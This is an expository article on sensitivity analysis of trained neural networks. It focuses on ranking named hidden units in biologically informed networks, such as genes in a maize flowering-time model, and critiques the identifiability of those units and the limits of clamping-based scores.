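# Sensitivity analysis of trained neural networks: ranking hidden pathways by their effect on predictions

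## What the method measures and where it comes from

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds when one part of the model changes. Researchers apply it to neural networks because a trained network consists of many numbers, which give little direct indication of which ones matter to a prediction. The part that changes is usually one of the network's inputs, but it can also be a quantity computed inside the network. In some networks, that quantity represents something with a name.

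For example, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, trained networks to predict from DNA alone how many days a maize plant takes to flower. Each network represents each gene with one number. The researchers set one gene's number a little above or below its usual value, left the other genes' numbers as they were, and recorded how much the predicted flowering date changed. They repeated this for roughly a thousand genes and ranked them by the size of the change. A gene called zap1 ranked second, and zcn8, which geneticists had already studied, was among the top hundred.

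### Genes, traits and networks

A plant's genotype is the genetic information in its DNA. A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position in the DNA where individuals differ by one letter. Gene expression is the activity of a gene, which laboratories usually measure by counting the RNA copies that cells make from it. A pathway is a set of genes, proteins and small molecules that interact to carry out a cell function, such as growth or an immune response. The phenotype is the observable outcome, such as height, yield or flowering time. Kontolati and colleagues use "pathway" more loosely than most biologists do, to mean the part of the network that belongs to a single gene or chemical.

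A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple calculations that runs in one direction, from inputs to output. Brosse, Guegan and colleagues (1999), in *The use of artificial neural networks to assess fish abundance*, built one small enough to describe in full. It estimated the density of one kind of fish at a spot in Lake Pareloup, in south-west France, from eight measurements of the spot, among them its depth, its distance from the bank and its cover of flooded vegetation. Between the eight inputs and the single output sat ten hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ, typically an S-shaped curve. For hidden unit j this gives

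h_j = φ(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j8·x_8 + b_j).

The output unit then combines the ten hidden values in the same way. A unit is called "hidden" only because it lies between input and output, and anyone who has the network can read its value for any sample. Many authors call a hidden unit a latent variable.

The fish network had 80 weights from inputs to hidden units, 10 from hidden units to the output, and 11 biases, for a total of 101 adjustable numbers. These start with random values, and training changes them step by step to shrink the gap between predicted and observed values. A trained weight is a weight's value after training.

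An analysis is post hoc if it begins after training and does not change the trained weights. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ante-hoc explanation, in which the model is designed to be interpretable. The maize study has elements of both, because its designers decided before training which hidden unit would represent which gene and produced the ranking afterwards.

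### Why the weights are not enough

In a linear regression, the coefficient of an input is the change in the output per unit change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. Brosse and colleagues warn that the weights of a neural network do not have this meaning.

In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* explained why a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence on a network's output. Its effects along different connections can cancel. The units that receive its signal may already be on the flat part of their activation curve, where more input barely changes their output, or may have only weak connections onward. And if the unit's value hardly varies from sample to sample, a constant could replace it.

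Their alternative was to measure what happens to the network's error when a unit disappears:

relevance of unit i = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i).

One test of the method used a toy problem with four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough for a perfect score. The trained weights nonetheless followed the correlations, averaging 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 training runs. The relevance scores were 5.36 for A and close to zero for the rest. Removing input B hardly affected the network's performance, even though B was correlated with the correct output and had a sizeable weight.

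This score is based on error, so computing it requires the true outcomes. Most later methods, including the maize ranking, measure the change in the prediction instead. The two approaches can give different results because a unit may change predictions without making them more accurate.

### Derivatives and profiles

Much of the early work on input sensitivity comes from ecology, where researchers had found that networks predicted well and wanted to know why. In *Application of neural networks to modeling nonlinear relationships in ecology*, Lek (1996) reported that a network explained 96% of the variation in the density of trout spawning sites, compared with 47% for linear regression on the raw variables and 72% on transformed variables. A network that accurate presumably contained information about trout habitat, but that information was difficult to extract.

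One approach uses partial derivatives. The sensitivity of the prediction ŷ to input i is ∂ŷ/∂x_i, the slope of the prediction as that input alone changes by a tiny amount. For a network with one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum at the output, the chain rule gives

∂ŷ/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j · φ′(z_j) · w_ji,

where w_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, v_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and φ′(z_j) is the slope of the unit's curve at its current position. The formula contains most of Mozer and Smolensky's objections to reading weights. Terms of opposite sign cancel, and a unit on the flat part of its curve contributes almost nothing, whatever its weights. The slope also differs from sample to sample, so an analyst computes the derivative at every sample and then summarises, often by averaging the absolute values. *Dynamic modeling of PISA achievement scores*, a December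 2025 study of school test results, still follows this recipe and credits it to a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos and co-workers.

In Lek's profile method, the analyst moves one input across its whole range while keeping the others at set values, such as their minimum, median and maximum, and plots the prediction. The resulting curve can reveal a peak or a plateau that an average slope would hide. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) point out a weakness in *NeuralSens*, which is that some combinations of input values may never occur in the data. For example, a profile of the fish network could set depth at its maximum and distance from the bank at its minimum, but the lake may have no such spot.

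Both methods change one thing at a time, and the measured effect can depend on the state of everything else. *Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes* (2018) demonstrates this with inputs that are either on or off. It defines the sensitivity to input i as the prediction with the input on minus the prediction with it off. In a linear model, this difference is always the coefficient w_i. With interactions between pairs of inputs, it becomes w_i + Σ_j x_j·θ_ij, where θ_ij is the strength of the interaction between inputs i and j, so it varies with the other inputs present. Neural networks generally have no formula this simple, and the study computed the differences numerically. Any ranking with one number per input therefore averages over contexts in some way, and an input that matters a great deal in a few contexts can rank below one that matters slightly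 in all of them.

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on trout spawning data in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003). They judged partial derivatives the most useful and the profile method next. Adding noise to the inputs and computing importance from the weights both ordered the variables well, but the results were unstable. The comparison deserves some caution because nobody knew the true contributions of the habitat variables, so the methods were judged on how complete a picture they gave rather than on correctness. Two of the three authors had also introduced the two top-ranked methods.

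Pizarroso and colleagues make the stronger claim that derivatives come out the same regardless of training conditions and network structure, provided the network predicts precisely enough. This seems too strong, because two networks can agree closely at every observed sample and still have different slopes there. The risk is greatest when two inputs always rise and fall together, because the data then provide no way to separate their effects.

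### From inputs to hidden units

Researchers have scored hidden units for as long as they have scored inputs, and Mozer and Smolensky did both. In one of their tests, the correct output was "on" if inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit came to respond to the rule and another to the exception. A derivative-based estimate of relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, which makes sense because the rule alone gets 15 of the 16 possible cases right. When they computed the same estimate from squared errors, the order reversed, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. However, they mainly wanted to find units they could delete, and it did not matter to them whether a unit represented anything.

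Ecologists mostly analyzed inputs rather than hidden units, probably because inputs have names that mean something to a biologist, such as "depth". Geneticists also focused on inputs for a long time. According to *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, a 2020 paper on networks that take gene expression as input, most published work identified the input genes that influenced a prediction, and very few studies tried to interpret the hidden units.

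Meanwhile, researchers working on image and text models had developed more careful scores for hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) builds on attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. It defines the "conductance" of a hidden unit as the share of that attribution that flows through the unit, and tests the measure on an image classifier and on a network that classifies reviews by sentiment. Conductance depends on both how strongly the inputs affect the unit and how strongly the unit affects the output. The maize procedure sets the unit's value directly and measures only its effect on the output.

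Biologists became interested in hidden units because of biologically informed neural networks, also called visible neural networks. In these networks, each hidden unit is assigned from the outset to a gene, pathway or other known entity, and the connections between units follow known biological relations. Selby and colleagues found 86 recent papers that built such networks. A score for a hidden unit in one of these networks is also a score for the assigned gene or pathway, at least if the unit really represents it.

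There is a practical reason to want such scores. The maize networks take in about 20,000 SNPs for each trait and route them through about 1,000 genes. A ranking of 20,000 SNPs is hard to use, since many of them have tiny effects and a SNP by itself may not indicate which gene is at work. Suppose twenty SNPs feed one gene's hidden unit, each shifts the unit's value by 0.05, and a shift of 1 in the unit moves the predicted flowering date by two days. If the responses are proportional, each SNP alone moves the date by a tenth of a day, and an analyst ranking SNPs would probably pass over all twenty. Together they move it by two days. In terms of derivatives, with u_j for the value of gene j's unit,

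∂ŷ/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂ŷ/∂u_j) · (∂u_j/∂x_i),

and a ranking of hidden units concerns only ∂ŷ/∂u_j, the effect of the gene's unit on the prediction, however many small contributions went into that unit. A gene is also something that a biologist can test. A laboratory can measure its expression, silence it or edit it.

Hidden units are harder to interpret than inputs. An input such as depth means the same thing in every fish network, before and after training. A hidden unit takes on its values during training, so its label is a hypothesis about what those values represent.

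### Three questions that a ranking invites

A list of genes in order of importance invites at least three different questions, and the word "important" suits all of them:

- Which hidden units move this network's prediction when an analyst changes them?
- Which genes vary together with flowering time in the data? Association studies, which test genetic variants or genes one at a time, address this directly and need no neural network.
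- Which genes would change the flowering time of real plants if a breeder altered them?

The answers can differ, though users of a ranking often hope they agree. The first two differ in the toy problem with inputs A to D, where B was correlated with the outcome but barely affected the network's performance. The fish study shows how much the first answer can depend on the choice of model. Brosse and colleagues fitted linear regressions and networks to the same 306 samples. Flooded vegetation was never a significant variable in the regressions, but in the networks it was among the main influences on the predicted density of young roach, perch, rudd and pike. Other ecological work favours the networks' result. Whether flooding more vegetation would produce more young fish is a separate question, and neither model was fitted to experimental data that could answer it.

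Published work often moves from asking what affects a network's output to asking what causes outcomes in the world. *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy*, a 2018 study that used Lek's profiles among other methods, suggests that the results can help "to infer potential causal relationships". *The role of artificial intelligence in developing a banking risk index* (2023) describes its sensitivity analysis as a way to determine the "causal importance" of financial ratios. It added noise to each ratio and recorded the change in the network's output, without changing any bank's actual finances.

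## Giving hidden units names and checking that the names hold

Designers choose the label for each hidden unit before training. For the maize networks, Kontolati and colleagues made about a thousand of these choices per trait, one for each gene, based on data rather than textbook knowledge. Their procedure limits which genes can appear in the ranking and explains part of the evidence they later offer for the labels.

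### How a maize gene gets its unit

The data come from a field experiment with 693 maize lines, a line being a strain whose plants are genetically almost identical. For each line, the researchers had SNPs, gene expression and four flowering times: the days until the plants shed pollen and until they put out silks, each in Nebraska and Michigan. They used the expression data only to design the networks, since breeders rarely have such data for new plants.

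The researchers first chose genes with Elastic Net, a form of linear regression with two penalties on the coefficients. The L1 penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and the L2 penalty shrinks all of them. The researchers regressed each flowering time on measured gene expression and kept every gene with a nonzero coefficient. Their chosen mix of penalties left 848 to 1,271 genes. For pollen shedding in Michigan, the finished networks reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.663 on test lines. (Spearman correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.) With the L1 penalty alone, only 50 to 131 genes remained and the correlation fell to 0.596. With less weight on L1, up to 2,251 genes remained and the correlation was 0.652, a difference well within the spread across data splits. The researchers therefore kept about a thousand genes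 because that predicted well, not because they estimated that this many genes control flowering.

Because Elastic Net is linear, this step can exclude some of the genes that a neural network might be best at detecting. A gene whose expression matters only in combination with another gene's may show no linear relation to flowering time, in which case it gets no unit and cannot be ranked. The selection also depended heavily on how the researchers split the data, so a gene can have a unit in some of their networks and none in others.

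The second step linked SNPs to the chosen genes using expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are places in the genome where a DNA difference goes along with a difference in some gene's expression. For each chosen gene, the researchers kept the roughly twenty SNPs most strongly linked to its measured expression.

They recorded these links in a mask, a table with a one where a SNP may feed a gene's unit and a zero where it may not. A mask for three SNPs and two genes could look like this:

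| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| SNP 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SNP 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SNP 3 | 0 | 1 |

Gene A's unit can depend on SNPs 1 and 2, and gene B's unit on SNPs 2 and 3. The maize mask also allows a SNP to feed more than one gene's unit, as SNP 2 does here.

Each gene has its own subnetwork, which takes in only that gene's SNPs, passes them through 128 hidden units and puts out one number. That number is the named unit, and the 128 units behind it have no names. A final network, which also has 128 hidden units, takes in the numbers for all the genes and computes the predicted flowering time. For the two genes above, this gives

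u_A = f_A(x₁, x₂), u_B = f_B(x₂, x₃), ŷ = h(u_A, u_B, r),

where f_A and f_B are the gene subnetworks and h is the final network. The subnetworks allow SNPs within a gene to interact, and the final network allows genes to interact. In simpler designs, a single weight connects each gene to the outcome and can serve as a crude importance score. The maize design has no such weight, which is why the researchers needed a sensitivity analysis.

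The remaining input, r, comes from a residual network, which takes in the SNPs that the mask assigns to no gene. This network has no biological constraints and also outputs a single number. Without it, the effect of an unassigned SNP could reach the prediction only through assigned SNPs that vary with it, and would be attributed to the wrong genes. However, the part of the prediction that comes from the residual network has no biological name. Kontolati and colleagues include the residual network in their general design, though their summary of the maize version describes only the gene subnetworks and the final network.

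Training adjusts all these parts together to reduce the squared error of the predicted flowering time. Measured expression does not appear in that objective. The unit u_A is "gene A" only because of the set of SNPs that feed it.

### Wiring from databases

Most earlier networks of this kind based their connections on curated databases. DCell, a 2018 model of yeast growth, follows the Gene Ontology, a catalogue in which narrow biological processes nest inside broader ones. P-NET, which Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, uses 3,007 pathways from the Reactome database to tell primary prostate cancers from metastatic, treatment-resistant ones. Its genes feed narrow pathways, which feed broader ones. *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* applies the same rule to 2,086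 Gene Ontology processes in a hierarchy up to six levels deep. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* that training in these designs can change a weight only if the database lists one of the two items it connects as a child of the other, and that all other weights stay at zero.

A name from a database draws on more biological knowledge than a name from one eQTL search, but little of that knowledge is built into the network. Thapa and colleagues point out that Reactome describes molecular reactions in detail, while modellers often keep only the hierarchy of pathway names and the lists of member genes. This leaves out which members activate a pathway and which inhibit it. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) compared pathway-based networks with randomised counterparts in *Sparsity is All You Need*,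 and suggested that the annotations themselves may be too noisy or that current methods do not explore them well enough.

The designs also differ in how many units share a name. According to Selby and colleagues, DCell gives each process six hidden units, while most other designs use at most one per entity. With six units, an analyst must choose whether to perturb them together or one by one, and the two methods may produce different rankings. The maize networks avoid this problem by reducing each gene to one number.

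### What the wiring leaves open

A mask limits which inputs can influence a unit, but the unit could still perform many calculations on those inputs. In May 2026, Caranzano, Sanavia and colleagues tested whether training finds the right calculation in *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*. They generated outcomes with a "teacher" network whose weights and pathway values they knew, then trained "student" networks on the inputs and outcomes alone.

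The student networks had noiseless data, the right type of model and exactly the teacher network's wiring. Even so, a student could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly without recovering either the weights between genes and pathways or the pathway activations (the values of the pathway units for each sample). This failure occurred in classification, regression and survival tasks, and with different biological structures and network depths. Recovering the weights and activations is harder with data from real organisms, because the data are noisy and the network's wiring is partly wrong.

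*ORN*, a 2021 paper on inferring disrupted pathways in cancer, reported a similar result earlier. In 20 synthetic experiments, an ordinary network with S-shaped activations reconstructed the data about as well as the paper's more constrained model, but recovered the true pathways with only around 50% accuracy.

The underlying problem is a lack of identifiability. A quantity inside a model is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it uniquely. Two lines of arithmetic are enough to show how a hidden unit can fail this test:

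u = 3x₁ + x₂, ŷ = 2u
u = −6x₁ − 2x₂, ŷ = −u

Both networks predict 6x₁ + 2x₂ for every plant, so no amount of flowering data can distinguish them. But the second network's unit has the opposite sign to the first's and twice its spread. A biologist who took a high value of u to mean "this gene is very active" would draw opposite conclusions from the two networks.

A ranking does not need the sign or the scale. Kontolati and colleagues clamp a unit one standard deviation above its mean and then one below, and average the absolute changes in the prediction. Suppose the first unit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Clamping the first unit at +1 and −1 moves the prediction by +2 and −2. Clamping the second at +2 and −2 moves it by −2 and +2, so both units score 2. A plain derivative does depend on sign and scale, because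 ∂ŷ/∂u is 2 in the first network and −1 in the second.

The same holds for any unit that training stretches, flips or shifts, because the next layer begins with a weighted sum, whose weights and bias can undo the change. It does not hold if training changes the scale nonlinearly. Suppose u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ŷ = u, which gives a score of 1. Another subnetwork could output e^u instead, and the final network would then have to take the logarithm. That unit would have a mean of about 1.65 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so one standard deviation below the mean would be −0.51. Since e^u is never negative, the final network would have no training data for that input, and the score could be almost anything.

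Signal that moves from one named unit to another does more damage. In the small mask above, SNP 2 feeds both genes. If SNP 2 is the only one that affects flowering, these two networks make identical predictions:

u_A = 2x₂, u_B = 0, ŷ = u_A + u_B
u_A = 0, u_B = 2x₂, ŷ = u_A + u_B

If x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, gene A scores 2 and gene B scores 0 in the first network, and these scores are reversed in the second. Measuring in standard deviations therefore does not solve the problem. The scores can also reverse when the genes share no SNPs, because plants tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so a SNP that feeds only gene A can be nearly identical to one that feeds only gene B.

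Kontolati and colleagues cite the teacher-student experiment and respond mainly with an argument about permutation. In an ordinary fully connected layer, two hidden units can swap places, along with all their weights, without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists this among the simple symmetries that make networks non-identifiable. Kontolati and colleagues call permutation the strongest source of non-identifiability, and the maize mask prevents such swaps when two genes have different SNPs. They accept that sign and scale remain free, so they do not treat a unit's value as a biological measurement. In their simulation of shoot branching, the sign of the correlation between a unit and the true quantity flipped at random between training runs, but its strength stayed stable. They conclude that the information a unit shares with the real biology is "an invariant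 of the learned function".

That conclusion seems too strong. The two networks above compute the same function, but gene A's unit carries all the signal in one and is constant in the other, so the function alone does not determine what a unit shares with its gene. The stability they observed is reassuring for the simulation, which had only four named units, but it may not carry over to a thousand genes with overlapping and correlated SNPs.

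Some recent theory is more encouraging than the teacher-student result. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies networks whose units replace negative values with zero. It proves that when the weights meet certain conditions, no other weights, exceptional settings aside, give the same function, apart from those produced by swapping units or positive rescaling. A trained network need not meet those conditions. The theorem does not contradict the maize example, whose named units are linear. It also assumes that two networks agree on every possible input, and data on 693 lines, with SNPs inherited in blocks, fall far short of that. The limited variety of the plants is probably a more serious threat to the maize labels than the formal symmetries of networks. If so, lines in which neighbouring SNPs have separated would help more than a larger number of similar lines.

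### Tying units to measurements

The most direct check on a label is to compare the unit with laboratory measurements of the thing it stands for. Kontolati and colleagues correlated each gene's unit with the gene's measured expression, ignoring the sign of the correlation. They report moderate to strong correlations for many genes with high sensitivity scores, and they take this as an indication that the networks learned real biology without training on it.

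This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen each gene's SNPs for their association with that gene's expression. Many mixtures of those SNPs will correlate with expression to some degree, even before training. A fair baseline would be the same correlation in untrained networks with random weights, since only the improvement over that baseline could count as learning. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* similarly notes that researchers in the field often present the recovery of known relations as evidence of biological plausibility, although even untrained networks can produce importance maps that look meaningful. The maize study's plots of units against expression also show genes picked for their high correlations, so they show the best cases rather than typical ones.

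A low correlation is hard to interpret too. The unit depends only on DNA, whereas expression also varies with the tissue, the weather and the time of sampling. If a gene's SNPs account for 20% of the variation in its expression, no calculation based on those SNPs can reach a correlation above √0.20, or about 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 would be close to the maximum for that gene, but well below the maximum for a gene whose SNPs account for most of the variation.

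Pathways often have no single measurement to compare with, so researchers have relied on indirect checks. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, a 2021 paper, compared cancer cell lines that need the gene ITGAV to survive with cell lines that do not, looking at the units for pathways that contain ITGAV. The hypothesis was that those units would differ between the two groups and that units for other pathways would not. The second half is more informative, because training rewards a network for telling the groups apart, so some units on the way to the output have to differ whether or not they behave like the pathways they are named after.

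A stronger remedy is to bring the measurements into training. Kontolati and colleagues propose the loss

L = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + λ Σ_l (1 − ρ_l).

The first term is the mean squared prediction error over n samples. In the second term, ρ_l is the Pearson correlation between the unit values in layer l and the corresponding measurements, and λ sets the correlation's weight. A perfect positive correlation adds nothing to the loss, no correlation adds λ, and a perfect negative correlation adds 2λ. The term therefore determines a unit's sign but not its scale, since multiplying a unit by a positive number does not change its correlation with the measurements. Penalizing the squared difference between unit and measurement would also determine the scale.

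The correlation term improved predictions in the shoot-branching simulation but not in the maize data, and forcing units to match measurements exactly made predictions worse. A likely reason is that measured expression is a noisy snapshot, and a unit that has to reproduce it is less free to carry other information from its SNPs that predicts flowering. The term also requires measurements for at least some of the training samples, and once a network is trained to increase the correlation, the correlation is no longer an independent check on the units' names, at least for those samples. The ranked maize networks were trained on squared prediction error alone, so their ranking does not benefit from the term.

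Selby and colleagues mention restricting weights to positive values, which fixes a unit's direction without any measurements. This makes the model less biologically realistic, because a gene can then no longer inhibit a pathway. For SNPs, the choice of which of the two letters counts as the higher value is arbitrary, so the restriction makes little sense unless someone first makes that choice.

Kontolati and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the units' values, rather than the weights, cannot be negative. This constraint does not break the sign symmetry on its own, although they say it does. If u lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − u, and the next layer can undo the flip by reversing the sign of a weight and adjusting its bias. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee by adding a penalty on the size of the units' values. Under its assumptions, each unit corresponds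 to exactly one underlying variable, up to order and positive scaling. One assumption is that there are as many units as underlying variables. Nobody knows how many underlying variables flowering time has, and the maize researchers chose their number of units by predictive accuracy.

DCell and P-NET both add extra outputs at intermediate layers, so that pathway units contribute to the loss directly. In P-NET, these outputs predict the same disease state as the final output, so they train a unit to be informative about the disease, but not necessarily to behave like its pathway.

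### The case of zap1

The unit for zap1, the second-ranked gene, correlates poorly with the gene's measured expression. Kontolati and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but they treat the correlations as a partial check and conclude that sensitivity scores "offer a more reliable measure of gene importance". Their conclusion has some support, because zap1 also stands out in an association study that compared each gene's measured expression with flowering time in the same maize data.

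Alternatively, the unit labelled zap1 may not represent zap1. Its high score shows that the final network relies on the unit's output, but not what that output represents. Some of the unit's SNPs may lie near another gene that affects flowering, or plants may inherit them together with SNPs near such a gene. Training could then adjust the unit to carry that gene's information, whatever the unit's label. In that case the score would reflect the effect of a stretch of DNA, and silencing zap1 might have little effect on flowering.

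The association study links zap1's measured expression to flowering time, and the sensitivity analysis shows that the zap1 unit affects the predicted flowering time. This agreement does not establish that the unit represents zap1's expression. If the unit barely tracks the expression, the two findings are about different quantities with the same name. The findings are also not fully independent, since zap1 has a unit only because the Elastic Net selected its expression as useful for predicting flowering.

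A poor correlation would matter less for a gene near the bottom of the list. Training does little to correct a unit that hardly affects the prediction, so the unit's values can drift. For the second-ranked gene out of roughly a thousand, a wrong label could lead a laboratory to study the wrong target.

The existing data could help explain the mismatch between the zap1 unit and the gene's expression. An analyst could first predict zap1's expression directly from its SNPs. If even the best prediction is poor, the unit could not have correlated well with expression, and the mismatch reveals little about what the unit represents. The analyst could also compare the unit with the expression of neighbouring genes, since a better match with one of them would suggest that the label is wrong. A third check would be to retrain the networks with the correlation term applied to zap1. If zap1 then dropped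 far down the ranking while the predictions stayed as accurate, its original score probably came from something other than its expression. Until someone does this, the safest description of the second-ranked unit is "the unit that zap1's SNPs feed".

### Wrong connections

A label also depends on correct wiring, and both databases and eQTL searches can contain mistakes. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added wrong connections on purpose to study what happens to them. Their network, LEMBAS, simulates signalling inside a cell. It takes in the molecules that stimulate the cell and predicts the activity of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Each weight in the signalling part stands for an interaction listed in a database.

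The researchers used two datasets from macrophages, a type of immune cell, and a synthetic dataset with known true weights. They trained networks with an L2 penalty, which adds the square of every weight to the loss, so a weight tends to shrink towards zero unless it helps the predictions. They trained 450 networks, 50 for each dataset at each of three penalty strengths, and gave each network 100 random false connections. They then compared the sizes of the weights on the false connections and the database connections. Their measure, the relative residual area, is 0 if the false weights vanish, 1 if the two groups are equally large, and above 1 if the false weights are larger.

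The ratio of false to database weight sizes was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations, and it was lowest in the synthetic data. Stronger penalties tended to reduce it further. The two groups of weights had similar sizes at the start of training, so the gap came from training. The researchers call this effect self-pruning.

The two exceptions were the weaker penalties in the larger macrophage dataset. The middle penalty gave the best predictions for that dataset, so tuning for accuracy alone would have produced a network that did not preferentially shrink the false connections.

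Kontolati and colleagues cite this work as a sign that biologically informed networks can tolerate uncertain prior knowledge without losing their interpretability. The work supports the claim about tolerance better than the claim about interpretability. In the synthetic data, networks with a lower relative residual area had weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was only −0.379, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. Nordenstorm and colleagues describe good performance on their test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a network, and note that training could shrink many real connections along with the false ones. They also do not treat self-pruning as direct evidence about any individual connection.

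Self-pruning cannot restore a connection that the database lacks. It also does not address flipped or rescaled units, because both networks in the two-line example use the same connections. An L2 penalty favours some scales over others, since the squared weights add up to 14 in the first network and 41 in the second. But reversing the sign of all three weights in the first network changes neither its predictions nor its total of 14.

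Random connections are also easy mistakes to remove, since most of them carry nothing useful. An eQTL mask is likely to contain mistakes that are harder to remove. For example, a SNP may be in gene A's column because it varies with A's expression, even though it affects flowering through the gene next door. Since that SNP does help to predict flowering time, a penalty on useless weights is unlikely to shrink its weight much, and its effect will still be attributed to gene A.

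## Perturbing one unit and scoring the change

Kontolati and colleagues rank each gene, whatever its unit represents, by how far the average prediction moves when they fix that unit at the same value for every plant. Because they average over plants before measuring the change, a gene can rank last even when it accounts for much of the variation in the predictions.

### The clamping procedure

For one trained network, the procedure is as follows:

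1. Run the network on held-out plants, meaning plants that played no part in training. Record the mean prediction ŷ₀ and the value of every gene's unit in every plant.
2. For gene j, compute the mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of its unit across these plants.
3. Set the unit to μ_j + σ_j in every plant, leave the other units at their recorded values, and compute the new mean prediction ŷ₊.
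4. Set the unit to μ_j − σ_j in every plant and compute the mean prediction ŷ₋.
5. Average the two absolute changes:

score_j = ½ · ( |ŷ₊ − ŷ₀| + |ŷ₋ − ŷ₀| ).

With h for the final network, u_ij for the value of gene j's unit in plant i, and n plants, the first clamped mean is

ŷ₊ = (1/n) · Σ_i h(u_i1, …, μ_j + σ_j, …, u_ik).

Kontolati and colleagues then average each gene's score over all the trained networks that contain the gene, and rank the genes by the result.

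The score is in days, so a score of 2 means that the average predicted flowering date moves by two days. It also takes little compute, because the perturbation comes after the gene subnetworks and only the small final network has to run again. A clamped value may be unrealistic for a plant if it rarely occurs with the values of the plant's other units, but most of the alternatives have this problem too.

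Other studies shift a unit's value instead of clamping it. This preserves the differences between samples in that unit, which clamping removes. Chen, Li and Xu (2026), in *GeneCytNet*, add 0.2 standard deviations to the value of a hidden module, a group of genes with related activity, and record the change in the predicted probability of rheumatoid arthritis. For the module they link to the immune signal IL-6, the probability rose by 0.12 after an upward shift and fell by 0.10 after a downward one. They simulated their data without any information about particular immune signals, so these numbers are not evidence about arthritis.

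### An interaction that scores zero

An example constructed for illustration has four named units and the prediction

ŷ = 2a + 0.5b + 3cd.

The units are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the mean prediction is 0. Clamping a at 1 raises the mean to 2, and clamping it at −1 lowers the mean to −2, so a scores 2. Similarly, b scores 0.5. Clamping c at 1 leaves 2a + 0.5b + 3d, which has a mean of 0, and clamping it at −1 also gives a mean of 0. So c scores 0, and by symmetry so does d.

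Yet c and d account for most of the variation in the predictions. The variances of the three terms are 4, 0.25 and 9, which add up to 13.25, so the cd term accounts for 9/13.25, or 68%, of the variance. If c rises from 0 to 1, the predicted flowering date moves three days later in a plant with d = 1 and three days earlier in a plant with d = −1, so the average over the two plants does not change.

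If the analyst takes the absolute change in each plant before averaging, c and d move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Clamping a at 1 changes a plant's prediction by 2(1 − a), and the average of |1 − a| is about 1.17, so a scores 2.33. This is more than 2 because each plant moves from its own value of a, not from the mean. The score for b is 0.58. Clamping c at 1 changes the prediction by 3d(1 − c), and the average absolute change is 3 × 0.80 × 1.17, or 2.79. The score for d is also 2.79.

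Kontolati and colleagues suggest that the maize ranking highlights genes that may take part in epistasis, an interaction in which the effect of one gene depends on the state of another. They suggest that methods testing one gene at a time would miss these genes. Their network can learn such interactions, but their score is poorly suited to finding them. A gene that acts only through a balanced interaction, as c does, would rank at the bottom. A gene at the top may interact with others or may just have a large effect of its own, and the score can't be used to tell which.

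The network already computes a separate prediction for each plant, so the per-plant version requires no extra runs. Kontolati and colleagues have released their trained networks and a notebook for running them, so the comparison should be fairly easy. The two versions are most useful together, because a gene with a small change in the mean but a large average change per plant is a good candidate for an interaction, though a curved response can produce the same pattern.

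Critics of sensitivity analysis have long objected to changing one thing at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found many published papers that did this, although only a small proportion of the models were demonstrably linear. In *sensobol* (2021), Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues explain that holding all other factors at nominal values explores too little of the input space and cannot detect interactions. Clamping is better because the other units keep the values they had in real plants. The individual predictions contain information about interactions, which is lost only when the analyst averages them.

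### A curved response that scores zero

In a second constructed example, the prediction is a², where a is again normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This could describe a gene with an optimum, where both low and high activity delay flowering. The mean prediction is 1. Clamping a at 1 or −1 also gives a prediction of 1, so a scores 0 even though the prediction depends only on a. Clamping a at two standard deviations gives a prediction of 4 and a score of 3.

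The score would be zero even without a normal distribution. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so clamping a unit one standard deviation away gives every plant a squared distance equal to that average. Any purely quadratic part of the response therefore adds nothing to the change in the mean. Only a distance of one standard deviation has this property, and Kontolati and colleagues use it throughout. A larger perturbation would not help in the first example, however, where c and d still score 0 at two standard deviations.

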